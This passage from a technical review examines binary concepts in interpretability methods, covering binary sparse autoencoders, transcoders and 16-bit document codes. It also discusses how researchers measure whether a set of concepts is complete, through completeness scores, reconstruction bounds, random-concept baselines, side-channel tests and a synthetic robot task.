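| Heavy-tailed function | 98.4% | 96.1% | 98.3% | 79.5% |
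| Median threshold after training | – | 90.0% | – | 70.7% |

With the sigmoid, outputs become almost fully binary only at a scale where training breaks down. The heavy-tailed function gets a high score and the best accuracy.

In the first row, only 3.9% of the outputs were close to 0 or 1, yet the rounded network still classified 95.5% of the images correctly, so the score does not measure how much rounding lowers accuracy. For a sigmoid with a tuned scale, rounding lowered accuracy only from 96.1% to 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.0% to 78.7% on CIFAR-100. A high score matters more for interpretation, because Park and colleagues name a concept using only images whose outputs are close to 0 or 1, and a score of 3.9% would leave few such images.

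The score also depends on the steepness of the curve. A sigmoid of scale 10 gives an output between 0.01 and 0.99 for any input within 0.46 of the threshold, and at scale 50 this band shrinks to 0.09. Raising the scale therefore raises the score even if the inputs stay the same. But steepness does not explain the heavy-tailed function's score. For the tested parameter pairs that can reach 0.99, its band extends about 0.21 to 0.25 from the threshold. Fewer than 2% of the inputs fell within that band, compared with about 60% for the sigmoid at scale 50, whose band is much narrower. The heavy-tailed network must have moved its inputs further from the threshold, probably because its gradient fades more slowly there.

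### The cost of the code and the cost of training

Rounding at the median lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 95.6% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.2% to 70.7% on CIFAR-100. The network trained with the heavy-tailed function was at least as accurate after rounding as the ordinary network was before rounding, so using a binary code does not by itself cause this loss.

The accuracy loss comes from rounding features that the network learned to use as graded values. Part of it occurs because the head's weights no longer suit its inputs. When Wu and colleagues retrained the head of their rounded CIFAR-10 network in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, they recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy. The rest was probably lost because the features had not developed into useful yes-or-no distinctions.

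The straight-through estimator avoids this loss because the network computes with zeros and ones throughout training. Its accuracy was still 1.3 points below the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 points below on CIFAR-100, because its gradients are approximate. The sigmoid of scale 1,000 lost 16 and 23 points because its gradients vanish. The binary code itself causes almost no loss of accuracy on these two tasks.

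The same figures weaken the case that binary concepts improve accuracy. In Park and colleagues' main comparison, the binary WideResNet leads by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100, but here it leads by only 0.3 points because this ordinary network reached 79.2% before rounding.

Making the last layer binary loses little accuracy because the head needs only enough information to identify the class. Choosing among 100 equally common classes takes 6.6 bits, and the layer has hundreds of binary units. The loss of accuracy should be larger in layers that must pass on more than the class.

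Park and colleagues' other experiments fit this expectation. With step functions in every layer of a WideResNet, their best method scored about 7 points below the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and about 21 points below it on CIFAR-100. They also replaced the activation functions in the last 4 to 32 layers of two language models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-3.5-9b. Accuracy on common-sense questions fell as the number of binary layers grew, though less with the heavy-tailed function than with the straight-through estimator. Each binary layer also makes training harder, so imperfect training may explain part of these losses.

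On small tabular datasets, the loss in performance seemed to depend on whether the task was to predict a number or a yes-or-no answer. Binary hidden layers raised the typical error by about 5% on two numerical tasks. On two yes-or-no tasks, they lowered the area under the ROC curve only slightly, from 0.831 to 0.828 and from 0.787 to 0.778. The two measures are not directly comparable, but we would expect this pattern if predicting a number requires features that can vary by degree.

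### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models instead try to explain what an existing model represents, without class labels to guide them. In each layer, the model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, and each number usually responds to many unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a combination of a few features drawn from a much larger set. If x is the original list, the version that Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, used as their starting point computes

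x̂ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec

The encoder W_enc gives every feature a strength. TopK keeps the k largest strengths, for example 32, and sets the others to zero. The decoder W_dec has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's strength and adds the results. Training reduces the squared difference between x and the reconstruction x̂. The constants b_enc and b_dec shift the values.

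Most of their experiments used a close relative, the transcoder, which predicts the output of one component of the language model from that component's input. Their transcoders also had a direct linear path from input to output. This side channel passes on some graded information even when the features are binary.

Activation strengths make the features harder to interpret. In SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, Quirke and colleagues examined a feature that responds to documentation inside Python code. That description fits the upper 70% of the feature's activation range. At lower strengths, the feature is active in many contexts unrelated to code. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would miss these weak activations, which the decoder also uses.

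Quirke and colleagues removed the distinction by setting every strength that survives TopK to 1. They trained these binary versions with a straight-through estimator.

### How the features scored

To measure interpretability, Quirke and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.1 explain 400 features. For each feature, the model read 40 passages covering the whole range of activation strengths and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to judge 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. In the detection test, it judged whether the feature was active anywhere in the passage. In the fuzzing test, it judged whether a highlighted token had activated the feature.

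The score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of activations it recognized, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of activations it missed. If it recognizes 45 of 50 activations and raises 10 false alarms, the score is 90/105, or 0.86.

When every feature counted equally, the binary transcoders for SmolLM2-135M scored at least as well as the graded ones on fuzzing, in every layer and for every k. But they reconstructed the original values less accurately. When Quirke and colleagues inserted the reconstructions into the language model, its error in predicting the next token rose more than with graded features.

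The binary transcoders also had more features that were active very often. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was active on over half of all tokens, while no graded feature was active on more than a tenth. These frequent features tended to have low scores, and an average that counts every feature equally gives them little weight. Suppose nine features score 0.9 and are each active on 1% of tokens, while a tenth scores 0.5 and is active on half of them. The plain average is 0.86, but weighting each feature by how often it is active lowers the average to 0.56.

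With this weighting, the advantage disappeared, and the graded transcoders for SmolLM2-135M were often slightly more interpretable. The weighted average is more relevant to anyone who wants to explain a particular output, because the active features will usually include some of the frequent ones. That person also can't safely ignore the frequent features. Quirke and colleagues sorted a binary transcoder's features by interpretability into groups with about the same number of activations, and switched off one group at a time. Two groups with very high interpretability scores had a larger effect on the language model's error, but nearly all the others had about the same effect as each other.

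Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once stored in weak activations moved into the frequent features. They conclude that some mixing of meanings may be impossible to remove, though they say they cannot prove it, and they advise against binary features for most purposes. Some features may also be frequent because they track quantities that vary on every token. The best single yes-or-no summary of such a quantity is often a split near its middle, so a feature that makes this split is active about half the time.

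Their results for a larger model are more favorable to binary features. The table shows the average F1 scores on SmolLM2-1.7B.

| Test on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, all features equal | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, all features equal | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Weighting lowered the binary scores here too, but they were still higher. These results come from one training run, while the small model's are averages over three. Even so, these results show that the reversal may depend on the language model.

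Binary features also did well when a simple classifier used a few features to recognize a known property of a text. They scored higher than graded features in three of four layers (66.9% to 60.3% in layer 9, for example) but lower in the first (64.5% to 69.4%). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites another 2025 finding that rounding features after training can improve such classifiers. Feature strengths may therefore hurt more than they help in recognizing a property.

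Part of the loss in reconstruction quality may again come from training. With Adam, a standard optimizer, the binary autoencoders used almost none of their features, so Quirke and colleagues switched to another optimizer. Some of their models still had many features that never activated. Replacing the straight-through gradient estimator with a different one improved reconstruction, so the straight-through results overstate the unavoidable loss.

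### Penalizing frequent features

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, report nearly the opposite pattern. They found frequent features in ordinary sparse autoencoders and largely avoided them in a binary one. Their model has no TopK step. Instead, the training objective penalizes features that are active too often, as well as features that rise and fall together. For a feature that is active on a share p of the examples in a batch, the frequency penalty is proportional to

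−p log₂ p

This is 0.5 for a feature active half the time and 0.07 for one active 1% of the time, so a frequent feature is worth keeping only if it improves the reconstruction considerably.

Cho and colleagues tested autoencoders on five layers across two Llama models. The binary autoencoder had more active features than any of the alternatives in four of the layers, but its average interpretability score was lower than that of a graded TopK autoencoder in all five. A feature's score was the share of test examples that a language model judged to fit its explanation. In layer 11 of the smaller model, the binary autoencoder had 5,464 active features with an average score of 0.38, while the TopK autoencoder had 3,417 with an average score of 0.45.

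Cho and colleagues attribute the lower average to additional features that are real but hard to describe, and note that the best 3,500 binary features in that layer average 0.57. But dropping weak features would raise any method's average. The 2,684 TopK features with nonzero scores also average about 0.57. The binary autoencoder therefore found about 30% more features of the same average quality, a smaller advantage than one would infer from the raw counts.

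Cho and colleagues' way of counting activations also favors rare features. For each token, they considered only the ten features whose values differed most from their own averages. A feature that is active half the time always differs from its average by 0.5, whether it is on or off, so it is seldom among the ten. Cho and colleagues say that both the training penalty and this measure suppress frequent activations. Their interpretability scores therefore do not cover the features that lowered the weighted averages in Quirke and colleagues' experiments.

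Frequent activation need not be a defect. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies features active on more than a tenth of tokens in ordinary sparse autoencoders and argues that they are not defects. A property such as "is a noun" would apply to many tokens and still be easy to name. The problem with the frequent binary features is their low scores, not their frequency.

### Sixteen bits for a document

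Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, tested a much smaller binary code on whole texts. They trained an encoder to turn a text's embedding, the list of 1,024 numbers with which a language model summarizes the text, into 16 bits, each zero or one. A linear decoder reconstructed the embedding from these bits. As with the autoencoders, the training used no class labels.

Under the objective, about six bits should be active per document, and each bit should be active about equally often. Without the second requirement, six bits were always on and ten always off, so every document had the same code, which was perfectly binary but carried no information about the text.

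On 127,600 news items, the 16 bits explained 16.0% of the variation in the embeddings. Principal component analysis, which finds the best 16 graded numbers for this purpose, explained 24.5%. Even 32 bits explained at most 23.2%. The 16-feature comparison uses the same number of features for both methods, but a graded number takes up far more storage than a bit.

Poor training is unlikely to explain most of this gap. If a quantity follows a bell curve, recording only whether it is above or below average preserves at most 2/π, or about 64%, of its variation. Sixteen graded numbers that explain 24.5% would explain about 15.6% after this split, close to the 16.0% that Iacus and Qi obtained. An older method, iterative quantization, reached 17.2% with about eight active bits per document, so some improvement is possible.

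Another comparison measures how much information is lost when a feature's strength is discarded and only whether it is on or off is kept. Iacus and Qi set HypotheSAEs, a sparse autoencoder for texts, to keep six of 16 graded features per document. These features explained 21.6% of the variation with their strengths included, and 14.1% when the decoder was refitted to use only which features were active. About a third of the variation they explained therefore depended on their strengths. The bits that Iacus and Qi had trained as binary explained 16.1% under the same refitting, so training for a binary code recovered part of the loss.

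Much less was lost for classification. A simple classifier using the 16 bits assigned the news items to four topics with 85.6% accuracy, averaged over the topics, compared with 91.1% using the full embeddings. The 16 bits kept 94% of the accuracy but only 65% of the variation that 16 graded numbers could explain. Embeddings from four other language models gave similar results. This contrast supports the explanation for the image classifiers, where the head only had to recover the class.

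Readers don't have to interpret strengths when concepts are binary, but they may have to interpret combinations of bits instead. Each of the 16 bits was active in 34% to 40% of the news items, far too many for a narrow topic. To interpret one, Iacus and Qi held the other 15 fixed. Among two large groups of sports reports that differed only in bit 8, 46% of those with the bit on mentioned a touchdown or a quarterback, compared with 2% of the others. In that context, the bit separates American football from other sports. It is also on in many documents unrelated to sport, where it must mean something else.

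### Properties that come in degrees

Some properties are naturally present or absent, such as a trunk. Others, such as size or color, come in degrees, and a binary concept can record only whether they exceed some limit. Several concepts can together record more. Suppose that birds in a dataset range evenly from 10 to 50 centimeters in length. A single concept, "longer than 30 centimeters", leaves a quarter of the variation in length unexplained. Concepts for 20, 30 and 40 centimeters leave only a sixteenth. In general, m evenly spaced limits leave

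1/(m + 1)²

of the variation. Each of these concepts has a clear meaning, and together they can give a linear head more flexibility than the length itself. With a positive weight on "longer than 20 centimeters" and an equal negative weight on "longer than 40 centimeters", the head favors medium-sized birds. With length as a single graded feature, it could only favor longer birds or shorter ones.

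A network may instead learn to distinguish the same four ranges of length with only two concepts, one that is on above 30 centimeters and another that is on from 20 to 30 and from 40 to 50. The second concept has no natural name. Training for accuracy alone does not favor the three readable concepts over these two.

Cho and colleagues expect their autoencoder to split continuous properties, such as the red, green and blue values of a color, into several binary features. They also tested a decoder that combines bits into numbers, much as binary notation does, without changing its number of directions. With four bits per number, the reconstruction error in layer 11 fell by 40%, and the number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841. Cho and colleagues hypothesize that many of the original features were fragments of continuous properties, which would explain these results.

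A network may also need graded values in its intermediate steps even when its final answer is yes or no. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced how a small language model decides whether to close a list in Python code with one bracket or two. One part of the network averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and the size of this average represents how deeply the list is nested. A later part compares the average with a threshold and responds only to nested lists. Rounding every signal to yes or no could therefore lose the nesting depth, although rounding only the final result would do little harm.

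An implicit concept bottleneck model can still use continuous values in intermediate steps, because only the last layer of its extractor is binary. For example, it can compute a bird's size in earlier layers and output only the comparisons that help identify the species. Binary concepts are a drawback mainly for users who want to know the degree itself. A doctor might want to know how large a tumor is, not only that it exceeds some limit.

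Iacus and Qi's results on text hint that graded properties lose more when made binary. In tweets about airlines, a classifier using their 16-bit codes was 97.6% accurate at identifying which of six airlines a tweet was about, but only 54.4% accurate at classifying its sentiment into three categories. In tweets about breaking news, it identified the event far more reliably than whether the tweet spread a rumor, even though rumor status was a yes-or-no label. The pattern may therefore have more to do with how prominently the embeddings represent topics than with whether a property is graded. Iacus and Qi do not separate the effect of the code from the effects of the embeddings and the choice of texts.

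Quirke and colleagues suggest mixing binary and graded features, with the data determining how many of each a model has. This would suit the properties better, but the model would lose the simple rule that every concept is either present or absent, and someone would still have to interpret the strengths of the graded features.

### Borderline cases

A threshold can exaggerate small differences and erase large ones. With a threshold of 30 centimeters, birds of 29.9 and 30.1 centimeters get different values, while birds of 31 and 50 centimeters get the same one. If the concept has a weight of 2 for some species, the first difference changes that species' score by 2 points and the second doesn't change it.

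Rounding uncertain outputs need not reduce accuracy. With the heavy-tailed function, 1.6% of outputs on CIFAR-10 were not close to 0 or 1. In a layer of 400 units, that would be about six per image, too few to change most predictions. But those six look as certain as the rest in the explanation, although a slightly different photograph might have reversed them, and they are the values a user would most want to check. To reveal the uncertain concepts without giving the head extra information, a designer could show users each output before rounding and pass only the rounded value to the head.

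In sparse autoencoders, a zero can be even more misleading. Quirke and colleagues describe a binary feature for words related to searching that received perfect interpretability scores. In the passages where it was active, it did not activate on some other instances of "search". The test did not detect these gaps because its negative examples were random passages, few of which mention searching. TopK may be one cause, since it keeps only the k strongest features for each token. A zero can therefore mean that other features were stronger, not that the property was absent. Park and colleagues' concepts don't have this problem, because each unit compares its own input with a fixed threshold.

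Park and colleagues' concepts still force intermediate cases into one of two groups. The language model describes one of the five most important concepts for Bewick's wren as a contrast between hooked or spear-like bills and stout or conical ones. The wren has a slender, slightly curved bill, and Park and colleagues place it in the first group because such a bill suits catching small insects. A user who reads "hooked or spear-like" would picture a rather different bird.

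## Whether high accuracy shows that concepts are complete

Park and colleagues consider their concepts complete because a network that uses nothing else classifies images about as well as an ordinary one. This argument is much weaker for models that pass graded values or extra information to the head, because their accuracy may come from something other than the concepts a reader sees. A classifier can be accurate even when its concepts are chosen at random.

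### Three meanings of completeness

Researchers use the word "complete" for three properties of a set of concepts:

- Task completeness: the concepts suffice to predict the correct label.
- Model completeness: the concepts suffice to reproduce the outputs of a particular model, including its mistakes.
- Attribution completeness: the contributions that an explanation assigns to the concepts add up to the model's output.

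In the example with four animals, "striped", "has a trunk" and "maned" are enough to label every photograph correctly. Suppose an ordinary network mistakes lions in tall grass for tigers. The three concepts are still complete for the task, but they cannot reproduce this network's outputs because none of them represents grass.

Park and colleagues define completeness in terms of the task. Their network has the other two properties by design, because its head is linear and receives only the binary concepts.

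The binary network can be as accurate as the ordinary one without giving the same answers. If each misclassifies a quarter of the CUB photographs, their answers could differ on up to half of them.

### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea of measuring completeness in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. Earlier methods identified concepts that mattered for a prediction, but a set of important concepts may still explain little of what a network does.

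Yeh and colleagues represent each concept as a direction in the space of a trained network's features. For each part of an input, such as a patch of an image, they measure how closely its features point in that direction, and they set weak values to zero. They then train a small network to turn these concept scores back into features, which they pass to the original head. If A_concepts is the best accuracy they can reach this way, A_model the accuracy of the original network and A_random the accuracy of guessing, the score is

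completeness = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

Using only "striped" and "has a trunk", a model can classify the four animals with 75% accuracy, compared with 100% for a perfect model and 25% for guessing. The completeness of the two concepts is therefore (0.75 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.67.

On movie reviews, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. Two responded mostly to criticism and two mostly to praise. The original network classified 90% of the reviews correctly as positive or negative, and guessing gives 50%, so the accuracy using the concepts was about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or 88.8%. However, the small network received four numbers for each ten-word stretch of a review, so it could use where each concept appeared, which a reader who knows only the four concepts can't do.

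Yeh and colleagues also give an example of why concepts need to be judged as a set. Suppose each concept is on half the time, independently of the others, and the label is 1 if an odd number of them are on. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the label, so the score is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1.

With just two such concepts, the same example shows how much the completeness score depends on the method used to predict the label from them, even though the concepts contain the same information. A network with a hidden layer can compute the label exactly, which gives a score of 1. A linear head can be right on at most three of the four combinations, or 75%, which gives a score of 0.5.

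The score also mixes task completeness with model completeness, because it compares two accuracies that are both measured against the true labels. If the original network misclassifies 10% of the reviews and the concept-based predictions are wrong on a different 10%, the score is 1, even though the network and the concept-based predictions disagree on 20% of the reviews.

### Bounds from reconstruction

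In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) measure model completeness without using the true labels. They add an encoder E and a decoder D to a trained network f(x) = h(g(x)). The encoder turns the network's features into concept values, and the decoder turns those values back into features. A sparse autoencoder is one such pair.

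They define three errors, each a root-mean-square difference over the images:

- Reconstruction error compares the features g(x) with the decoded features D(E(g(x))).
- Fidelity error compares the output f(x) with h(D(E(g(x)))), the output of the original head on the decoded features.
- Model completeness error compares f(x) with the output of the best possible head on the concept values E(g(x)).

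The errors satisfy

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L is the head's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the head can magnify a difference between two inputs.

The left inequality holds because decoding the concepts and applying the original head is one way to predict from them, and the best head can't do worse than that. The right inequality holds because the decoded features are slightly wrong, and the original head can magnify each error by a factor of at most L. If the decoder restores the features exactly, all three errors are zero.

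The actual error is often far below the limit because errors in different features can cancel. Suppose a head multiplies two features by 3 and 4 and adds the results. Its Lipschitz constant is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Feature errors of 0.3 and 0.4 have a combined length of 0.5 and change the output by 2.5, which equals the limit of 5 × 0.5. Errors of 0.4 and −0.3 have the same combined length but leave the output unchanged, since 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.

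Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with five kinds of encoder and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit for features taken just before the final layer, and about a tenth for features taken one stage earlier. Most reconstruction errors lay in directions that hardly affect the head, like the second pair in the example. The left inequality was much tighter. New heads trained on the concept values lowered the error by at most about 9% compared with the original head.

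A small reconstruction error implies that the concepts are nearly complete for the model, but they may also be complete when the error is large, since the information lost may be irrelevant to the output. For example, the 16-bit codes for news items lost most of the variation in the embeddings but still identified topics well.

Allowing any head also makes the definition of model completeness very permissive. In a finite set of images, each image may have its own combination of concept values. A head could then memorize the right output for each combination and have zero error on those images, whatever the concepts stood for. Making the concepts binary doesn't prevent this, since even 20 binary concepts have more than a million combinations. Kůr and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by training the heads on half of the images and testing them on the other half. They also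 note that their guarantees don't cover whether the concepts have a meaning.

### When contributions add up

Kůr and colleagues also show that the error in attribution completeness is at most the fidelity error plus an additivity error, which measures how far the sum of the contributions is from the output on the decoded features.

If the decoder and the head are both linear, the additivity error is zero. Adding a concept to an empty input then changes the output by the same amount as removing it from the full input, so the concept's contribution is unambiguous. In the experiments, the error was zero up to rounding for all four linear decoders.

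With a nonlinear head, the sum of the contributions can be meaningless. For example, if the label is 1 only when exactly one of two concepts is on, the output is 0 when both are on. Adding either concept to an empty input raises the output from 0 to 1, so measured this way each contributes 1 and the sum is 2. Removing either one from the full input also raises the output from 0 to 1, so measured that way each contributes −1 and the sum is −2. Kůr and colleagues also derived a limit on the error for such cases, but in their test with a nonlinear decoder it was 100 to 1,000 times the actual error or more.

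### Random concepts

Many recent models that don't use human labels pass CLIP's similarity scores for the concepts directly to a linear head. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) shows that such a model can be accurate even if its concepts are unrelated to the task.

CLIP represents an image as a list of numbers z, in their case 512 of them. Each concept is a direction in the same space, and its similarity to the image is a weighted sum of those numbers. If C is the matrix of all concept directions, the head receives s = Cz. With 512 independent directions, C has an inverse, so for any linear classifier with weights w,

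w · z = (w C⁻¹) · s

A linear head on the similarities can therefore do anything that a linear head on the original numbers could, even if the directions have no meaning. Wang and Paschke prove that if a linear head can separate the classes in CLIP's representation, then with high probability a linear head can also separate them using similarities to random directions, provided the number of directions grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

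On CIFAR-10, 64 phrases drawn at random from a dictionary were enough for about 90% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a linear head on all 512 numbers.

The table compares random phrases with concepts that a language model wrote for the task, using an existing method, LaBo. The last two rows come from Wang and Paschke's own model, which sorts images through a small decision tree with separate concepts at each branching point. UCF-101 is a dataset of human actions. The models used 60 concepts on CIFAR-10 and 200 to 400 on the other datasets.

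| Model and concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | UCF-101 | CUB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer, random phrases | 89.2% | 68.5% | 79.2% | 52.2% | 68.8% |
| Single layer, LaBo concepts | 90.9% | 71.0% | 84.6% | 65.1% | 69.9% |
| Tree, random phrases | 76.5% | 62.0% | 72.8% | 47.1% | 64.9% |
| Tree, chosen concepts | 91.6% | 72.3% | 84.6% | 65.7% | 70.8% |

Relevant concepts improved the single-layer model's accuracy by less than 2 points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, so its accuracy there is almost no evidence that the chosen concepts describe the images. On CUB, they improved accuracy by 13 points, so the choice of concepts mattered more for distinguishing birds. A few of the random phrases may fit the images by chance, but this could hardly explain the results on all five datasets.

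Wang and Paschke summarize the comparison as

improvement = (accuracy with chosen concepts − accuracy with random concepts) / accuracy with random concepts

On CIFAR-10, this is 1.9% for LaBo and 19.8% for the tree. The tree does better mainly because random phrases work less well in it, not because its chosen concepts work much better. Its 60 concepts are divided among four branching points, so each decision can use only about 15, and that many random directions are too few to separate the classes reliably. Accuracy is therefore more informative about the concepts in the tree than in the single-layer model.

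*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes judging a list of concepts without a head. The method compares images with the text of each concept, then averages the similarities over all images or within each class. The within-class averages are meant to separate concepts that capture something relevant from those that are prone to leakage. This avoids the problem of an overly capable head, but it relies on accurate similarities, and CLIP labels concepts badly on some images.

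The exact inverse requires graded values, because rounding each similarity to 0 or 1 discards the differences that the inverse depends on. Rounding reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because random binary concepts can still carry a lot of information, as Mahinpei and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

### A test with known answers

A method for measuring completeness should give a perfect explanation its best score and a meaningless one a low score. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, applied this test to two earlier methods, Yeh and colleagues' evaluation and the one that came with ICE. ICE finds concepts by factorizing a network's features and evaluates them by reconstructing those features.

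Kumar and Ahuja used a ResNet-50 that recognizes objects in the Caltech-101 photographs. Its final layer is linear, so the layer's weights, split into directions and their importances, explain its outputs perfectly. The researchers first replaced the importances with random numbers, then replaced the directions as well. The table shows how often each evaluation predicted the same class as the network.

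| Explanation | Yeh and colleagues' evaluation | ICE's evaluation | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random importances and directions | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

In Yeh and colleagues' evaluation, the fully random explanation scored far higher than the perfect one. The perfect explanation has a single direction per class, so the small network probably had to rebuild about 2,000 features from one number. With random directions, the network learned to recover the right class, but its class scores were off by 168 on average. A version that Kumar and Ahuja trained to match the class scores rather than the classes stayed at about 6% for all three explanations.

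ICE's evaluation detected the random directions but not the random importances, because it never uses the importances. A user who saw the random importances in an explanation would be misled.

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, SURF, trains nothing. It multiplies each concept's value by its stated importance, adds up the products for each class and compares the result with the network's output. One of its two error measures is the average difference between the class scores. The other is the share of probability that would have to move from some classes to others to match the network's prediction:

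probability error = ½ Σ_k |p_k − p̂_k|

averaged over the images, where p_k is the network's probability for class k and p̂_k is the one computed from the explanation. In the test, this error was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.86 with random importances and 0.88 with random directions as well. It therefore detected the random importances, even though 97.5% of the predicted classes were still right.

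The researchers then used SURF to compare seven methods of finding concepts in the same network, with five concepts per class. ICE's explanations gave the same class as the network for 98.9% of images, but their probability error was 0.63. A sparse autoencoder did best, with 99.2% agreement and an error of 0.20. Both methods would seem nearly perfect if judged only by the predicted class.

SURF tests attribution completeness, which is whether a reader can get the network's output by adding up the contributions in the explanation. A large error shows that the sum fails, but not that the concepts lack the necessary information, because a more complicated head might still extract it. Kumar and Ahuja prefer the simple sum because readers of an explanation have to do the same calculation. If the evaluation needs a trained network with a million parameters to get from the concepts to the prediction,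 the explanation doesn't give the reader that step.

### Switching off the side channel

High accuracy is even weaker evidence that the concepts are complete if the head also receives information through a side channel. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes running such a model twice, once in its default mode and once in a bottleneck mode, which replaces the content of the side channel with something that does not depend on the image, such as an average over the training images. In bottleneck mode, the head can distinguish images only by their concepts.

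The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the model gives the same prediction with and without the side channel. If the score is 60%, switching off the side channel changes the prediction for 40% of the images.

The score is an estimate from a sample. Debot and Marra use a standard inequality to bound its error. For n test images, the chance that the score is off by ε or more is at most 2 · exp(−2nε²). For a score of 60% on 1,000 images, they give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the formula gives about 56% to 64%.

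Researchers tested five kinds of models on photographs of celebrities and on pairs of handwritten digits, where the task was to add the two numbers. The most accurate models scored low on completeness, even on the addition task, where the digits determine the sum, and even when the model's head was flexible enough to compute it. Nothing in their training discouraged the models from using a side channel, so they used one even though they did not need it.

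Penalizing differences between the two modes largely solved the problem for the flexible heads, which then added the digits accurately from the concepts. Models with a linear head could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. The concepts contained the answer, but a linear head couldn't compute it, as in the example where exactly one of two concepts must be on. The side channel supplied combinations of concepts that the head only had to add up. A drop in accuracy in bottleneck mode therefore does not prove that the list of concepts lacks information.

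On the celebrity photographs, a linear model predicted whether a person was young with 84.9% accuracy without the penalty and 84.8% with it. Many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed units of the side channel without the penalty, but to concepts such as gray hair with it. A reader could not tell from accuracy alone that the two versions rely on very different information.

This score can be misleading too. If a model calls 80% of people young, a bottleneck mode that always answers "young" scores 80% without using any concept. The score also can't detect information that leaks through the concept values themselves, since both modes use them.

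Saralajew and colleagues instead train a linear classifier on the concept scores that a finished model shows its users, then subtract the classifier's accuracy from the model's. For a concept embedding model on CUB, the gap was 7.2 points when concept labels were decided by vote for each species and 15.3 points when each photograph had its own labels. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings closed the gap, so the gap isn't explained by the limits of linear classifiers. The model must be using information that the visible scores lack.

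### Robots with a missing concept

With real photographs, nobody knows exactly which properties determine the label, so it is hard to tell an incomplete list of concepts from a badly trained model. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this in *Measuring What Matters* by inventing a task in which a model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. The researchers wrote the rule that decides each robot's type.

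A robot has nine body parts that vary, and each has two main forms, such as a round or square head. Feet can be pointy or flat, with five subtypes of each, and hands come in six subtypes. All combinations together give 7,680 robots. The rule computes a score:

- add 6 for each of a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears
- add 8 for pointy feet
- subtract 3 for knees and 2 for elbows
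- subtract 16.5

The probability that a robot is a Glorp is σ(4.2 × score), where σ is the sigmoid function. A robot with a score of 0.5 has an 89% chance of being a Glorp, and one with a score of 1.5 or more is almost certainly a Glorp. The constant makes both types equally common. Someone who knew every body part could classify 99% of the robots correctly.

The researchers trained models on small, blurry pictures of 3,800 robots and tested them on 10,000 others. The training pictures included only six of the ten foot subtypes. All ten appeared equally often in the test pictures, so 40% of the test robots had a foot subtype that was absent from training.

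They compared two lists of concepts. The first had seven concepts from the rule, including whether the feet are pointy, but left out elbows. The second replaced the concept for pointy feet with six separate ones, such as "flat square feet", for the subtypes that appear in training. People might write the second list if they described the training pictures without knowing the rule.

The table shows the accuracy of a standard CBM, averaged over ten runs. An ordinary network reached 88%.

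| Concepts | Before corrections | After all corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Seven concepts from the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Six foot subtypes instead of pointy feet | 77.6% | 85.7% |

With the seven concepts, the corrected model was about 4 points more accurate than the ordinary network, but with the foot subtypes it was still about 2 points less accurate, even though every correction was right. When a robot has a new kind of foot, all six foot concepts are correctly marked "absent", and none of them can indicate that the foot is pointy. The model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

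Under the rule, a head given every concept except whether the feet are pointy can reach at most about 77% accuracy. This head was therefore about as good as it could be, and the entire shortfall on these robots came from the incomplete list of concepts.

The same calculation shows that the seven concepts are also incomplete. They omit elbows, which affect the label, and this limits accuracy to about 93%. Under Yeh and colleagues' formula, 92% accuracy gives a completeness of 1.1 relative to the ordinary network, but only 0.86 relative to someone who knows every body part. A set of concepts can match or beat a reference model and still lack information about the task.

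Three other kinds of models, which pass on more than the concept values, could in principle have recovered the missing property. None outperformed the ordinary network after corrections. The concept embedding model came closest, and its embeddings did contain the shape of unfamiliar feet. A classifier trained on robots with such feet could identify the shape from the embeddings with 99% accuracy, but one trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate, depending on the run. The model's head, also trained only on familiar feet, made little use of the information. Under a definition of completeness that allows any head, this model's representation would count as nearly complete for foot shape.

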